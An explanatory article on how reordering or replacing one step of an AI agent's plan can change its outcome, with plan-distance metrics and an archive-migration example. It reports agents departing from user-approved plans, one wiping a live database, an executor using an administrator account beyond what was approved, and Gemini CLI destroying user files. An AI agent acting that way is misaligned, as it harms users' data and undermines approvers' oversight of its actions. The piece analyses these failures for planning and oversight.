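# When Changing or Moving One Step of a Plan Sharply Changes Its Outcome

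## Plans, single-step edits and their outcomes

In artificial intelligence, a plan is a sequence of actions, or a partly ordered set of them, meant to take the world from a starting state to a goal. Examples include the list of commands a software agent uses to move a company's files and a robot's route through a warehouse. A single-step edit replaces one action, removes one action, or swaps two neighbouring actions. These are about the smallest changes possible, but they can leave the result unchanged or turn a success into a permanent loss, and the size of the edit gives little indication of which will happen.

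Much of the vocabulary for discussing plans comes from *STRIPS*, an early problem solver built at the Stanford Research Institute. It searches for a sequence of operators that leads from an initial model of the world to one in which a given goal holds (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971). Later researchers simplified the notation, and the simplified version is still in use.

A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. By the convention in *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (2021), any fact missing from the set counts as false, so if "copy exists" is not in the state, there is no copy. An action *a* consists of three sets of facts. Pre(*a*) holds its preconditions, the facts that must be true before anyone can carry it out. Its effects make up the other two sets: Add(*a*), the facts it makes true, and Del(*a*), the facts it makes false. *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas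 for Classical Planning* (2026) gives the standard rule for what happens next. If every fact in Pre(*a*) is in the current state *s*, the action is applicable, and carrying it out produces the state

s′ = (s ∖ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)

Applying an action removes the facts it deletes, inserts the facts it adds, and leaves all other facts unchanged. The goal is also a set of facts, and a state satisfies it if it contains all of them. A sequence of *n* actions passes through *n* + 1 states, including the initial one. *STRIPS Action Discovery* (2020) calls such a sequence valid when each action's preconditions hold in the state just before it and the goal holds in the last state. The University of Maryland's *Lecture slides for Acting, Planning, and Learning* also assign a cost to each action, so two plans that reach the same goal can have very different costs.

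### The archive plan and its four swaps

Suppose a company wants to move an archive to new storage. At the start, the original exists, and the catalogue that readers use to find files points to it. Five steps achieve the goal, which is a verified copy, free space on the old storage, a catalogue that points to the copy, and users who know about the move.

| Step | Preconditions | Facts added | Facts deleted |
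|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy the archive to new storage | original exists | copy exists; copy matches | none |
| 2. Check that the copy matches | copy exists; copy matches | copy verified | none |
| 3. Delete the original | original exists | old space free | original exists |
| 4. Point the catalogue to the copy | copy exists | catalogue points to copy | catalogue points to original |
| 5. Notify users | none | users notified | none |

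Step 2 is a check, meaning a step that stops the plan if a stated condition is false. It compares the copy with a checksum, a short fingerprint that the company computed when it first made the archive, so the check can run even if the original is gone. The first row of the table shows copying as always producing a matching copy. It normally does, but a disk fault or a dropped connection can produce a file that doesn't match. The classical notation cannot express that a step only normally has a given effect, and this omission matters.

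A five-step plan allows four swaps of neighbouring steps. Each swap moves two steps and leaves the other three in place, so all four swaps are the same size by any measure that counts changed positions.

If the copy and the check are swapped, the executor, the system that carries out the plan, looks for a copy that does not exist yet. The precondition is false, so the plan stops. The original is untouched, the catalogue is still correct, and the company has lost only a few seconds. This is a clean failure, meaning that the step has no effect and the executor is notified of this.

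That result depends on the executor stopping when the check fails and on the new storage being empty. In *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (2014), an action with a false precondition leaves the state unchanged, but this rule does not halt the sequence. An executor built that way would continue past the failed check, make the copy, and delete the original without anyone having verified the copy. If the storage already held a good copy from an earlier attempt, the check would pass on that old file, the copying step would overwrite it with a new, unchecked one, and the deletion would follow.

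Swapping the check and the deletion, by contrast, can lose the archive if the copy is bad. The plan's notation doesn't show this danger. Every precondition still holds when its turn comes, the final state is identical, and a program that tests validity would accept the new order. With a bad copy, the original plan stops when the check fails, and someone copies the archive again. In the swapped order, the executor has already deleted the only good version when the check reports the mismatch. Deleting the original is an irreversible action, meaning that no available later actions can undo its effects, and the swap moved it ahead of the step that guarded it. Since most copies are good, the swapped plan would probably also pass a trial run.

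The plan's author could have blocked this swap by making "copy verified" a precondition of the deletion. The swapped plan would then stop before deleting the original. But an ordinary delete command requires only that the file exists and that the caller has permission to remove it. An accurate description of the command therefore omits this safeguard, and only the order of the steps protects the original.

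Swapping the deletion and the catalogue update improves the plan. In the original order, the catalogue points to a deleted file for a time, perhaps a second or perhaps an hour, and anyone who looks up the archive then gets an error. If the executor crashes during that time, the error lasts until someone repairs the entry. If the catalogue is updated first, readers can always reach a file, and a crash between the two steps only leaves in use some disk space that the company meant to free. Both orders end in the same state, so comparing only the final states would miss the benefit.

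Swapping the catalogue update and the notice to users changes almost nothing. Some users may read the notice a moment before the catalogue is updated and have to try again. If the update then failed, the notice would be false, which is embarrassing but easy to correct.

Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, represents a plan as a partly ordered set of actions, with an arrow from one action to another when the second needs something the first produces. The archive plan has only two such arrows, from the copy to the check and from the copy to the catalogue update. No arrow joins the check to the deletion. A program that enforced only the order given by the arrows would prevent the one swap that harmlessly stops the plan, but would allow the one that can destroy the archive.

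### Approved plans and surprises

Someone who writes and carries out a plan alone can reorder it freely, but changes are harder to handle when different parties write, approve and execute the plan. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes such an arrangement for agents built on large language models. A planner turns the user's objective into a structured, multi-step plan. A verifier, which may be a human expert, a second model or a rule-based program, inspects the plan before execution. The version that passes inspection is the approved plan, which a separate executor carries out step by step.

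A verifier approves a plan based on its model of the world, but the world may change. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) models a surprise as an event during execution that unexpectedly makes some facts true or false. Tewari's examples are a cancelled flight and a software service that starts refusing an agent's requests. According to *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (2014), the robot system built around STRIPS in the early 1970s already had an execution monitor, PLANEX, to recognise failures and return the robot to its original plan.

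Tewari lists three options for an agent whose plan no longer fits: repair the plan and keep what still works, make a new one from scratch, or abandon the goal, for instance by handing the matter to a person. A single-step edit is the smallest kind of repair. It is attractive because making a new plan takes effort and because other people and programs may have arranged their work around the old one. Human overseers may also have approved the old plan, and their approval doesn't extend to similar plans.

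In the archive example, suppose the old storage is nearly full, other programs have started to fail for lack of space, and the checksum comparison will take an hour. The executor proposes to delete the original now and check the copy afterwards. A busy approver could easily accept this as a change of order, since it keeps all five steps and the same goal, and solves an urgent problem. But if the copy is faulty, the archive will be lost. A rule against all reordering would prevent this, but it would also stop the executor from updating the catalogue before the deletion, which the approver ought to welcome. Both edits change only the order of the steps, so whoever judges the request has to look at what the reordered steps do.

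### Edits, slips and how often agents depart from a plan

An edit changes the written plan before the executor acts on it, whereas a slip is when the executor departs from a plan that hasn't changed. Both can lead to the same actions. An executor that deletes the original before checking the copy endangers the archive whether it proposed swapping those steps or lost its place in the plan. With an edit, an approver can compare the two versions and intervene before the executor acts, but a slip can only be found afterwards, by comparing the record of what happened with the plan. An executor that deliberately changes the order without telling anyone has in substance made an edit, but it looks like a slip to the approver.

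Users often complain about such departures. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. They read samples to list 23 ways an agent can fail the person who delegated a task to it, then used a language model to find and label failures in the whole collection. This identified 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. Of these failures, 763 (11.5%) were labeled "execution deviation", which means that the agent departed from the expected procedure, including a plan it had proposed and the user had tacitly accepted, for example by skipping steps or doing them out of order. The researchers paraphrase one user's complaint as "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." The only more common failures were running on without progress (15.4%) and breaking an explicit instruction (13.0%).

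In the neighbouring categories, 117 instances involved plans that were themselves wrong, and 35 involved agents that kept to a plan after circumstances had changed. Users in this collection therefore complained about unwanted departures from a plan about twenty times as often as about unwanted persistence. This is weak evidence that persistence is rarer, since users may be less likely to notice an agent doing exactly what it promised.

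For a survey of 73 experienced users, Mittal and colleagues had a language model write short scenarios based on real reports. One scenario shows how harmful deviating from a plan can be. A user accepts a plan to stop an application from creating two kinds of notification. The plan includes an optional cleanup tool that the user can run later. Although nothing is wrong with this plan, the agent instead runs a command that wipes every document in the live database.

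The 11.5% is a share of complaints and doesn't directly measure the share of tasks in which an agent departs from its plan. People tend to post about what annoyed them. The communities also lean heavily towards programming, and one devoted to Anthropic's Claude models supplied nearly half of the posts that reported a failure. When two of the researchers labelled 95 posts by hand, they found that the labelling model was usually right when it reported a failure (precision 0.95) but missed about a third of the failures they had found (recall 0.66). The category is also wider than departures from an approved plan, because it includes steps that the user merely expected. Most importantly, how often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no correlation with how many survey participants had experienced it. Still, the figure shows that people who delegate work to agents regularly run into this problem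 and mind it enough to write about it.

Observing agents at work gives something closer to a rate. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three language models write a plan for each task and then carry it out in a generic loop, choosing one action at a time in response to what they last observed. The plan remained in view, but nothing enforced it. A rule-based program then tested whether the declared steps had occurred in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between. The models kept the order in 12–45% of runs on household tasks in a text simulation, web tasks from Mind2Web, and software repairs. (The abstract gives 22–45%, which leaves out the weakest result.) On a second set of web tasks, they kept it in 42–68% of runs. They followed longer plans much less often. In the household simulation, they kept the order in roughly 37–50%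 of runs for plans of four or five steps and 5–21% for plans of six or seven.

These were fairly lightweight models, and stronger ones may follow a plan more closely. The measurement is also less precise than the percentages make it seem. On 100 household runs, the program's agreement with two human judges was 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two judges agreed with each other hardly more, at 0.35. Careful people evidently disagree about whether an agent has followed a plan, at least when the plan is in ordinary language.

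Departing from the plan did not always prevent success. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent succeeded in 48% of household runs and followed the declared order in 27%. If both figures cover the same runs, the agent reached the goal in at least a fifth of them despite skipping or reordering steps.

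## Measuring the edit and the change in outcome

Showing that a small edit had a large effect requires measuring both plan distance and outcome distance. Plan distance is how much two plans differ as written, and outcome distance is how much the results of carrying them out differ. There are several ways to compute each distance, and one can give an edit the highest possible score while another gives it zero.

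### Counting the actions that change

The simplest plan distance comes from research on plan repair, where Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, argued that a new plan should stay close to the one it replaces. Saetti and Scala (2022), in *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation*, write the measure as

D(π, π′) = |π ∖ π′| + |π′ ∖ π|

The first term counts the actions in plan π that are missing from π′, and the second counts the actions in π′ that are missing from π. Each repetition of an action is counted separately, so if one plan copies a file three times and the other copies it once, the difference is two.

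Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2011), in *Planning with Partial Preference Models*, use a share instead of a count. With A(p) as the set of actions in plan p, their action distance is

δ_A(p, p′) = 1 − |A(p) ∩ A(p′)| / |A(p) ∪ A(p′)|

The fraction is the number of actions that appear in both plans divided by the number that appear in at least one. The distance is 0 if the plans contain the same actions and 1 if they have none in common.

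Neither formula accounts for order, so all four swaps in the archive plan have a distance of zero. This affects plan repair because some programs repair plans by minimising D. In Saetti and Scala's method, each action reused from the old plan counts as 0 and each action added or dropped counts as 1. The approved order therefore scores the same as one that deletes the original before checking the copy, so minimising D does not steer the planner towards the approved order.

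Substituting one action for another does produce a nonzero distance. Suppose the executor replaces "delete the original" with "wipe the old storage", which frees the space but also destroys the files that other programs keep there. This removes one action and adds another, so D = 2. The two plans share four of six distinct actions, so δ_A = 1/3. Moving the original to tape instead of deleting it would give the same values, even though that edit is probably safer than the approved plan.

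δ_A also counts padding, so if the executor adds a step that only lists the contents of a folder, δ_A rises to 1/6 and nothing else changes. *Evaluating Diversity in Classical Planning* reports a related weakness in two of the metrics it examined, which failed to tell similar plans apart or to identify plans with superfluous actions.

### Counting changes of order

Patrón and Birch (2009), in *Plan proximity*, objected that an action's position in a plan can drastically change the outcome. They compare plans the way programmers compare two versions of a file. The method finds the longest sequence of actions that appears in both plans in the same order, counts the actions left over in each plan, and divides their total by the combined length of the plans to give a number between 0 and 1. The plans (A, B) and (B, A) have a longest common sequence of one action, which leaves one over in each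 plan, so their distance is 2/4 = 0.5. D gives the same pair a distance of zero. Each swap in the archive plan also leaves one action over on each side, so each scores 2/10 = 0.2.

Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into another. Replacing a step takes one operation and swapping two neighbouring steps takes two, so replacing a step with one that wipes the whole storage counts as a smaller edit than telling users about the move one step early.

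For plans with the same actions, one can also count the pairs of actions whose order has reversed. This count shows how far a step has moved, which edit distance does not. Swapping two neighbouring steps reverses one pair, while moving the notice to users from the end of the archive plan to the beginning reverses four. Both changes have an edit distance of 2, because each takes one deletion and one insertion.

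How much an early change counts also depends on the measure. *Resolving State-Representation Mismatch* (2026) scores a predicted plan in two ways. Exact match is 1 if the prediction is one of the shortest correct plans, and 0 otherwise. Progress rate is the number of correct actions before the first mistake, divided by the length of the plan, so in a five-step plan a mistake at the first step gives 0 and a mistake at the last gives 4/5. Accepting every shortest correct plan is sensible for route-finding, but the scores would be badly misleading for the archive. In the classical notation, a plan that checks the copy after deleting the original is as short and as valid as the approved order, so it scores 1 on both measures. A plan that tries to check the copy before making it scores 0 on both, although that swap only stops the plan and does no harm.

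### Causal links and intermediate states

A causal link is a record that one action produces a fact that a later action needs. To cover the whole plan, researchers add a dummy action at the start that produces the initial facts and another at the end that needs the goal facts. Nguyen and colleagues define causal-link distance with the same formula as action distance, putting sets of links in place of sets of actions:

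δ_CL(p, p′) = 1 − |C(p) ∩ C(p′)| / |C(p) ∪ C(p′)|

In their worked example, the initial state contains the fact r1 and the goal is r3 and r4. One plan uses the actions {a1, a2, a3} and another uses {a1, a2, a4}. They share two of four distinct actions, so δ_A = 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Each plan also has two links that the other lacks. In the first plan, a2 supplies r3 to a3, and a3 supplies r4 to the goal. In the second, a1 supplies r1 to a4, and a4 supplies r4 to the goal. The plans share three other links, so there are seven in all and δ_CL = 1 − 3/7 = 4/7, or about 0.57. The distance by links is a little larger because a3 and a4 get the facts they need from different actions.

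The archive plan has nine links. Three valid swaps, including the one that can destroy the archive, leave all nine in place. Swapping the copy and the check breaks two links, because the check then runs before the copy has produced two facts that the check needs.

State-sequence distance compares the states that the plans pass through. For two single states, the distance is the share of facts not in common:

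Δ(s, s′) = 1 − |s ∩ s′| / |s ∪ s′|

If the longer plan has k steps and the shorter has k′, the distance between the plans is

δ_S(p, p′) = (1/k) × [Σ Δ(sᵢ, s′ᵢ) + (k − k′)]

where the sum runs from i = 1 to k′. The second term treats each missing state as completely different. Nguyen and colleagues also give a version in which the agent stays in its last state after the shorter plan ends.

When the copy is good, swapping the check and the deletion changes the state only after the second step. The approved plan then has five facts and the swapped plan has four. They share three of the six distinct facts, so Δ = 0.5. Averaged over five steps, δ_S = 0.10. The table gives the corresponding figures for the other edits, assuming that a plan stops at a failed check, that the wipe command has no preconditions, and that any link an edit doesn't break stays in place.

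| Edit to the archive plan | D | δ_A | δ_CL | δ_S | Edit distance | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap copy and check | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| Swap check and deletion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 2 | 1 |
| Swap deletion and catalogue update | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 2 | 1 |
| Swap catalogue update and notice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 2 | 1 |
| Wipe the storage instead of deleting the original | 2 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0 | 1 | not defined |

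No column distinguishes the two dangerous edits, the second and the last, from the others. State-sequence distance is highest for the swap that wastes a few seconds and zero for the wipe. The plan's facts don't include the other programs' files, so destroying them changes no state that the formula can compare.

### Choosing an outcome distance

One natural outcome distance is the number of facts that differ in the final state. Patrón and Birch use this count, known as the Hamming distance, and divide it by the number of facts in the model. Porfirio, Hsiao and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping Human-Like Planning via LLMs*, had language models turn household requests into robot plans and compared the results with plans that people had written. Their final-state similarity is

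1 − |F_h − F_l| ÷ |F_h − I|

where I is the initial state, F_h is the final state of the human plan and F_l is that of the model's plan. The denominator is how much the human plan changed, so a missing fact counts for more when the task was small. They reported this figure alongside D and edit distance, which keeps a difference in method separate from a difference in result.

Counting the facts that differ is a poor measure of the change in outcome for the archive. The model has eight facts. With a good copy, the swap that stops the plan differs from the approved plan in all eight, because it stops before anything happens. The other four edits in the table differ in none. With a bad copy, the approved plan stops at the failed check. The swapped plan that deletes first has a Hamming distance of only 2/8 from it, because the only differences are that the original no longer exists and the old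 space is free, even though the company has lost the archive.

Giving each fact a fixed weight wouldn't solve this, because a fact's importance can depend on other facts. The fact "original exists" matters little when there is a good copy and a great deal when there isn't, so a measure of harm has to be based on combinations of facts.

Money and time have familiar units, but someone has to set the exchange rate between them. Nguyen and colleagues score a plan as

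V(p, w) = w × time(p) + (1 − w) × cost(p)

where w is between 0 and 1 and lower scores are better. In one of their examples, a fast plan takes 4 units of time and costs 25, and a slow one takes 12 and costs 5. At w = 0.8, the fast plan wins by 8.2 to 10.6. At w = 0.5, the slow plan wins by 8.5 to 14.5. At w = 5/7, both score exactly 10 and the outcome distance is zero, even though one plan takes three times as long and the other costs five times as much. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, raise a similar problem when they discuss how strange a robot's plan looks to an observer. A difference in cost is a simple measure, but it works only if one knows the observer's costs and the observer cares about nothing else.

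An approver can instead test whether each plan has a given property, such as keeping a good version of the archive at every moment. If the copy is bad, swapping the check and the deletion fails this test, and the other three swaps pass. Another property is that the catalogue always points to an existing file. The approved plan fails that test, and updating the catalogue before the deletion passes, so the test registers the improvement. The weakness is that someone has to think of the property first, and neither of these would catch a plan that wipes other programs' files.

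Each of these distances also depends on the conditions of the run. Suppose the archive is worth €1 million and one copy in a thousand is bad. Deleting the original before checking the copy then loses nothing on most runs, €1 million in the worst case and €1,000 on average. The average is a reasonable measure for a company that moves thousands of replaceable files, but the worst case is a better guide for a single irreplaceable archive.

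### Is the change in outcome at most K times the edit?

It would be very convenient if small edits always had proportionately small effects. Formally, one would want a constant K such that, for every pair of plans,

outcome distance ≤ K × plan distance

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. With D or δ_A, no such K exists for the archive. Swapping the check and the deletion gives a plan distance of zero, and K times zero is zero for every K, but the swap costs €1 million if the copy is bad. Nor does such a K exist for any other measure that ignores order, if at least one reordering changes the outcome.

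Measures that depend on order have the opposite problem, because some K always works on a finite set of plans. If the smallest distance between two different plans is *m*, and no two outcomes differ by more than L, then K = L/*m* works, because K times the distance between any two different plans is at least L. This proof holds whatever the actions do.

So we need to know how small K can be. Suppose we measure an edit to the archive plan by the number of pairs of steps it reverses, and measure losses on a run with a bad copy. Swapping the check and the deletion reverses one pair and loses €1 million, so K must be at least €1 million per pair. With that K, the bound for swapping the catalogue update and the notice is also €1 million, although that swap only confuses a few readers. Moving the notice to the front reverses four pairs, so its bound is €4 million, which is more than the archive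 is worth.

A small K would be useful because it would also limit the effect of larger reorderings. Any reordering with *r* reversed pairs can be built from *r* swaps of neighbouring steps, so if each swap changes the loss by at most €10, the whole reordering changes it by at most €10 × *r*. However, the €10 limit has to hold at every order along the way, and testing the four swaps of the approved plan establishes it only for the first swap.

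Dividing the distance by the length of the plan requires an even larger K. Under Patrón and Birch's normalised distance, swapping two neighbouring steps in a plan of *n* steps gives a distance of 1/*n*, so if that swap can lose €1 million, K must be at least €*n* million. That is €5 million for the archive plan and €1 billion for a plan of a thousand steps. If plans can be of any length, no single K is large enough, even though the measure takes order into account.

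The outcome of a plan made of separate steps usually can't be discontinuous in the calculus sense. A function is continuous at a point if its value stays as close as one likes to its value at that point whenever the input is close enough to the point. If the nearest different plan is one unit away, no other plan lies within half a unit, so every outcome function is continuous at that plan. Discontinuity is possible only in special cases, such as when a plan contains a quantity that can vary smoothly, like a start time that can fall just before or after a deadline, or when different plans have a distance of zero. For ordinary plans, it is clearer to report the largest change in outcome that any single-step edit can cause, and to name the edit.

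### Different plans with the same result

A large plan distance is equally poor evidence of a large change in outcome. Nguyen and colleagues' example includes a third plan that shares no actions with {a1, a2, a3} and still reaches the goal. The action distance between these two plans is 1, the maximum. Their state-sequence distance is 13/18, or about 0.72, if the shorter plan's missing states count as completely different, and 0.5 if we assume the agent stays in its final state.

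*Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2023) compares two 15-step plans that deliver the same crates to the same places and differ only in which of two trucks they use. Nine steps in each plan name the truck, so the plans share only 6 of 24 distinct actions, a similarity of 0.25. Measured by states, their similarity is 0.79. Unless something distinguishes the trucks, most people would call these the same plan. Bryce, in *Landmark-Based Plan Distance Measures for Diverse Planning*, also warns that plans can differ in form but be identical in meaning. He proposes comparing which landmarks they satisfy, where a landmark is a fact that any successful plan must make true at some point.

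Abdelwahed and colleagues compare the order in which plans achieve their subgoals. They write one letter for each step, with X for a step that achieves none, and compute

similarity = 1 − (positions that differ) / (length of the string)

The two truck plans correctly score 1. The measure also distinguishes two plans that contain the same actions but deliver one crate at different times, which action distance treats as identical. In the archive example, the approved plan becomes XVFCN, for verified copy, free space, catalogue and notice. Each of the three valid swaps exchanges two neighbouring letters and scores 0.6, so the measure does not distinguish the swap that can lose the archive from the one that improves the plan.

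### Do richer measures predict outcomes better?

Causal-link and state distances use more information than action distance, so one might expect them to track outcomes more closely. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) describes a lane change that shows why. An autonomous car can signal before it changes lanes or after it has finished. The two plans contain the same actions, so the action distance between them is zero, but their intermediate states differ in a way that matters to other drivers.

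Kulkarni and colleagues asked 20 licensed drivers to mark which steps of simulated car plans made sense to them, then fitted models that predicted these ratings from the action, causal-link and state distances together. The best model, a random forest, explained 90% of the variation for the car and 75% for a delivery robot. A ridge regression, which gives each distance a fixed weight, explained only 54% and 31%. This is evidence that the distances together help predict how people see a plan, and that the relationship isn't a simple weighted sum. The ratings may also partly reflect risk, since plans in which the robot stacked cups on electronic devices received the lowest scores. But the study measured whether behaviour looked reasonable, and the archive swap looks reasonable to a busy approver.

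The other evidence is weaker. Nguyen and colleagues assume that plans with different actions, causal links or states are less likely to be equally good for a user. On a set of delivery problems, they found that plans required to differ in their actions were on average 1.26 times as far apart in states and 1.99 times as far apart in causal links. Plans required to differ in their states were only 0.49 times as far apart in actions. The measures are therefore not interchangeable, but these ratios compare distances between plans and don't measure loss or harm. Abdelwahed and colleagues judged their measures against their own intuition, using pairs of plans they had picked to show strengths and weaknesses.

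The richer measures also require more information. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, action distance requires only the two plans, state distance requires a simulator to find the states they pass through, and causal-link distance requires a model of what each action needs and produces. Any error in the simulator or the model carries over into the distance. If the archive plan's author had listed "copy verified" as a precondition of the deletion, the plan would have ten links, the dangerous swap would break one, and δ_CL would be 0.10 instead of 0. The measure would then at least detect the edit, but the harmless swap of the copy and the check would still break two links and score 0.20.

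Combining the plan and outcome distances into one number doesn't fix these faults. Patrón and Birch define plan proximity as 1 minus a weighted average of their plan distance and the distance between the expected final states. If the weights are equal and the copy is expected to be good, as everyone expects, deleting before checking has a proximity of 0.9, while the swap that harmlessly stops the plan has 0.4. An average also lets a small edit offset a large change in result, the combination an approver most needs to see.

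Goldman and Kuter (2015), in *Measuring Plan Diversity*, also found flaws in existing measures and proposed a distance based on how well a compression program can shrink two plans together. This avoids the choice between comparing actions, links or states, but a compressor has no information about which file is irreplaceable. Coman and Muñoz-Avila (2011), in *Generating Diverse Plans Using Quantitative and Qualitative Plan Distance Metrics*, consider distances built on domain knowledge more useful in practice, but note that they may take substantial work to write. For the archive, such a distance could give a very high score to any edit that moves a deletion ahead of its check, however many steps the edit involves, but someone would first have to record which check guards which deletion.

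## What later steps lose when one step is replaced or removed

A step affects the rest of a plan through the facts it makes true or false. When an executor proposes to replace or remove a step, an approver can therefore trace what the later steps would lose:

1. List the facts that the old step makes true.
2. Find the later steps that need any of those facts. Treat the goal as one more step at the end, as causal-link distance does.
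3. Ask whether the new step, or another step that runs early enough, makes the same facts true.
4. Ask what else the new step makes true or false, and whether any later step depends on that.

The new step's own preconditions must also hold at that point in the plan. Removing a step works like replacing it with one that does nothing.

Suppose the executor drops the check from the archive plan. The check produces one fact, "copy verified". No later step lists that fact as a precondition, so the other four steps run without an error and the executor deletes the original. Only the goal, which specifies "a verified copy", depends on the fact. If the goal had specified "a copy", the trace would show no loss.

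Suppose the executor wants to replace the copying step with a "move" command. Moving a file between two disks means copying it and then deleting the source. The new step still produces "copy exists" and "copy matches", so the preconditions of the check and the catalogue update still hold. But it also makes "original exists" false, which violates a precondition of the deletion step, so the deletion fails. The executor might then propose dropping the deletion, since the old space is already free. The resulting plan is valid and one step shorter, but it destroys the original before anyone has checked the copy. The deletion's failed precondition was the only sign of this problem in the notation, and it disappears when the deletion is dropped.

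### Substitutes with the same listed effects

Some replacements leave the later steps with everything they had before. Tewari calls such a replacement an effect-equivalent substitute. In the classical notation, action *b* is an effect-equivalent substitute for action *a* if the preconditions of *b* hold where *a* stood and

Add(b) = Add(a) and Del(b) = Del(a)

If a substitute action has the same effects as the original, both turn the same state into the same next state, so the facts available to every later step stay the same. This condition is stricter than necessary, because the substitute doesn't need to produce a fact that neither a later step nor the goal uses.

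The guarantee covers only the facts that someone wrote down. Suppose the executor can't reach the new storage over the office network and proposes copying the archive another way. The plan's notation would treat both a commercial transfer service and an administrator account as perfect substitutes for the original step. The service might charge €300 and give an outside company access to personal records. The administrator account might copy the archive for free, but the copy would then belong to the administrator, and readers who followed the updated catalogue would get an access error.

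The administrator account may also give the executor more power than the approver intended. If the executor is still using that account when it deletes the original, it could mistype the path and delete files that an ordinary account couldn't.

The approver can represent the access problem in the model by adding "readers can open the copy" to the effects of the ordinary copying step and to the preconditions of the catalogue update. The administrator's copy then no longer counts as equivalent. But people tend to notice such a condition only after its absence has caused trouble, because the ordinary command had always made it true. An approver should therefore compare the two commands themselves, including their costs and the accounts they run under, as well as their entries in the model.

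### How many steps need rechecking

Tracing by hand is easy with five steps. For longer plans, Tewari gives a formula for how much rechecking to expect. If a step breaks and has no equivalent substitute, the approver has to recheck that step and every step that depends on it, directly or through other steps. Let *n* be the number of steps in the plan and *r*(*a*) the number of other steps that depend on step *a* in this way. If *a* breaks, 1 + *r*(*a*) steps need rechecking. If every step is equally likely to break, the expected number is the average over all steps:

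(1/n) × Σ (1 + r(a)) = 1 + R/n

Here R is the sum of all the *r*(*a*), which equals the number of ordered pairs of steps joined by a dependency path.

In a chain of ten steps, the first has nine dependents, the second has eight, and so on down to zero, for a total of R = 45. The expected number of steps needing attention when one breaks is therefore 1 + 45/10 = 5.5. If the same ten steps form two separate chains of five, each chain contributes 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 dependent pairs, so R is 20 and the expected number falls to 1 + 20/10 = 3. If the steps are independent, R is zero and only the broken step needs attention.

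In the archive plan, the check and the catalogue update depend on the copy, the deletion depends on the check, and the notice depends on the catalogue update.

| Broken step | Steps that depend on it | Steps to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | check, deletion, catalogue update, notice | 5 |
| Check | deletion | 2 |
| Deletion | none | 1 |
| Catalogue update | notice | 2 |
| Notice | none | 1 |

R is 6, so the expected number is 1 + 6/5 = 2.2. Only two of these dependencies appear in the plan's preconditions. The other two are that a sensible person would check the copy before deleting the original, and would point the catalogue to the new location before announcing it. With only the listed preconditions, R is 2 and the expected number is 1.4. The formula is exact, but the accuracy of its result depends on how accurately the dependencies are recorded.

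When one of *n* steps fails, the expected number of steps to recheck is at most (*n* + 1)/2. A single chain reaches this maximum. With *w* separate chains of equal length, the expected number is (*n*/*w* + 1)/2. For a thousand steps, that is 500.5 in one chain and 50.5 in ten. Where the work allows it, splitting a plan into separate chains therefore leaves far fewer steps to recheck after a single failure. If several steps fail at once, the number to recheck is at most the sum of their individual numbers, and it is smaller when they share dependents.

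Tewari's paper is a preprint dated November 2026, but readers don't have to take much of its formula on trust, because the derivation only involves counting. Tewari also confirmed the formula by enumeration on 600 random plan graphs.

The formula counts steps to recheck and does not measure harm. Replacing the archive plan's deletion with a command that wipes the old storage gets the lowest possible count because it affects no later step, but it destroys other programs' files. The count is the most steps that removing the old step can break, since an equivalent substitute would leave all its dependents intact. It does not include damage that the new step causes elsewhere. For example, the deletion doesn't depend on the copy if only the listed preconditions are considered, so an approver who rechecked only the copy's dependents would miss that the "move" command breaks the deletion.

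### Clean failures, silent failures and the Gemini CLI case

A step with a false precondition ideally fails with an error, as when the executor tries to check a copy that doesn't exist yet. But some real commands run anyway and do something else. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, calls this a silent failure, meaning that an action has the wrong effect without signaling an error. One example is an instruction to replace lines 40–52 of a file. If the file has since shifted by one line, the edit overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. Adding or dropping an earlier step that inserts a single line can cause this, because it moves everything below that line.

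A widely reported case from July 2025 appears to have followed this pattern. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager at the security company Cyware, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. According to Slashdot, quoting Mashable, he asked it to move the files from some coding experiments to a new folder. The AI Incident Database's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), which reproduces an article from the news site Winbuzzer, gives a fuller account. Gupta asked the agent to rename its working directory and move the contents into a new subdirectory. The agent correctly replied that it couldn't rename a directory from inside it, and suggested creating a new folder and moving the files there.

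According to Gupta's analysis, the command to create the folder failed and the agent didn't notice. When the destination doesn't exist, the Windows move command uses it as a new name for the file. The table shows what this sequence does to three files with made-up names.

| Command | Result if the folder exists | Result in Gupta's account |
|---|---|---|
| Create the folder "project" | an empty folder | no folder |
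| Move "notes" to "project" | "notes" is in the folder | "notes" becomes a file named "project" |
| Move "budget" to "project" | both files are in the folder | "budget" takes the name "project" and overwrites the contents of "notes" |
| Move "code" to "project" | all three files are in the folder | "code" overwrites the contents of "budget" |

At the end, only the last file's contents remain. When Gupta couldn't find the new folder, he asked the agent to undo its actions, but it failed.

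Each move needed the folder to exist, and only the first command could create it. This case also shows a weakness of the average in Tewari's formula. With 100 files, the plan has 101 steps and R is 100, so breaking a step chosen at random affects 1.99 steps on average, but breaking the first command affects all 101.

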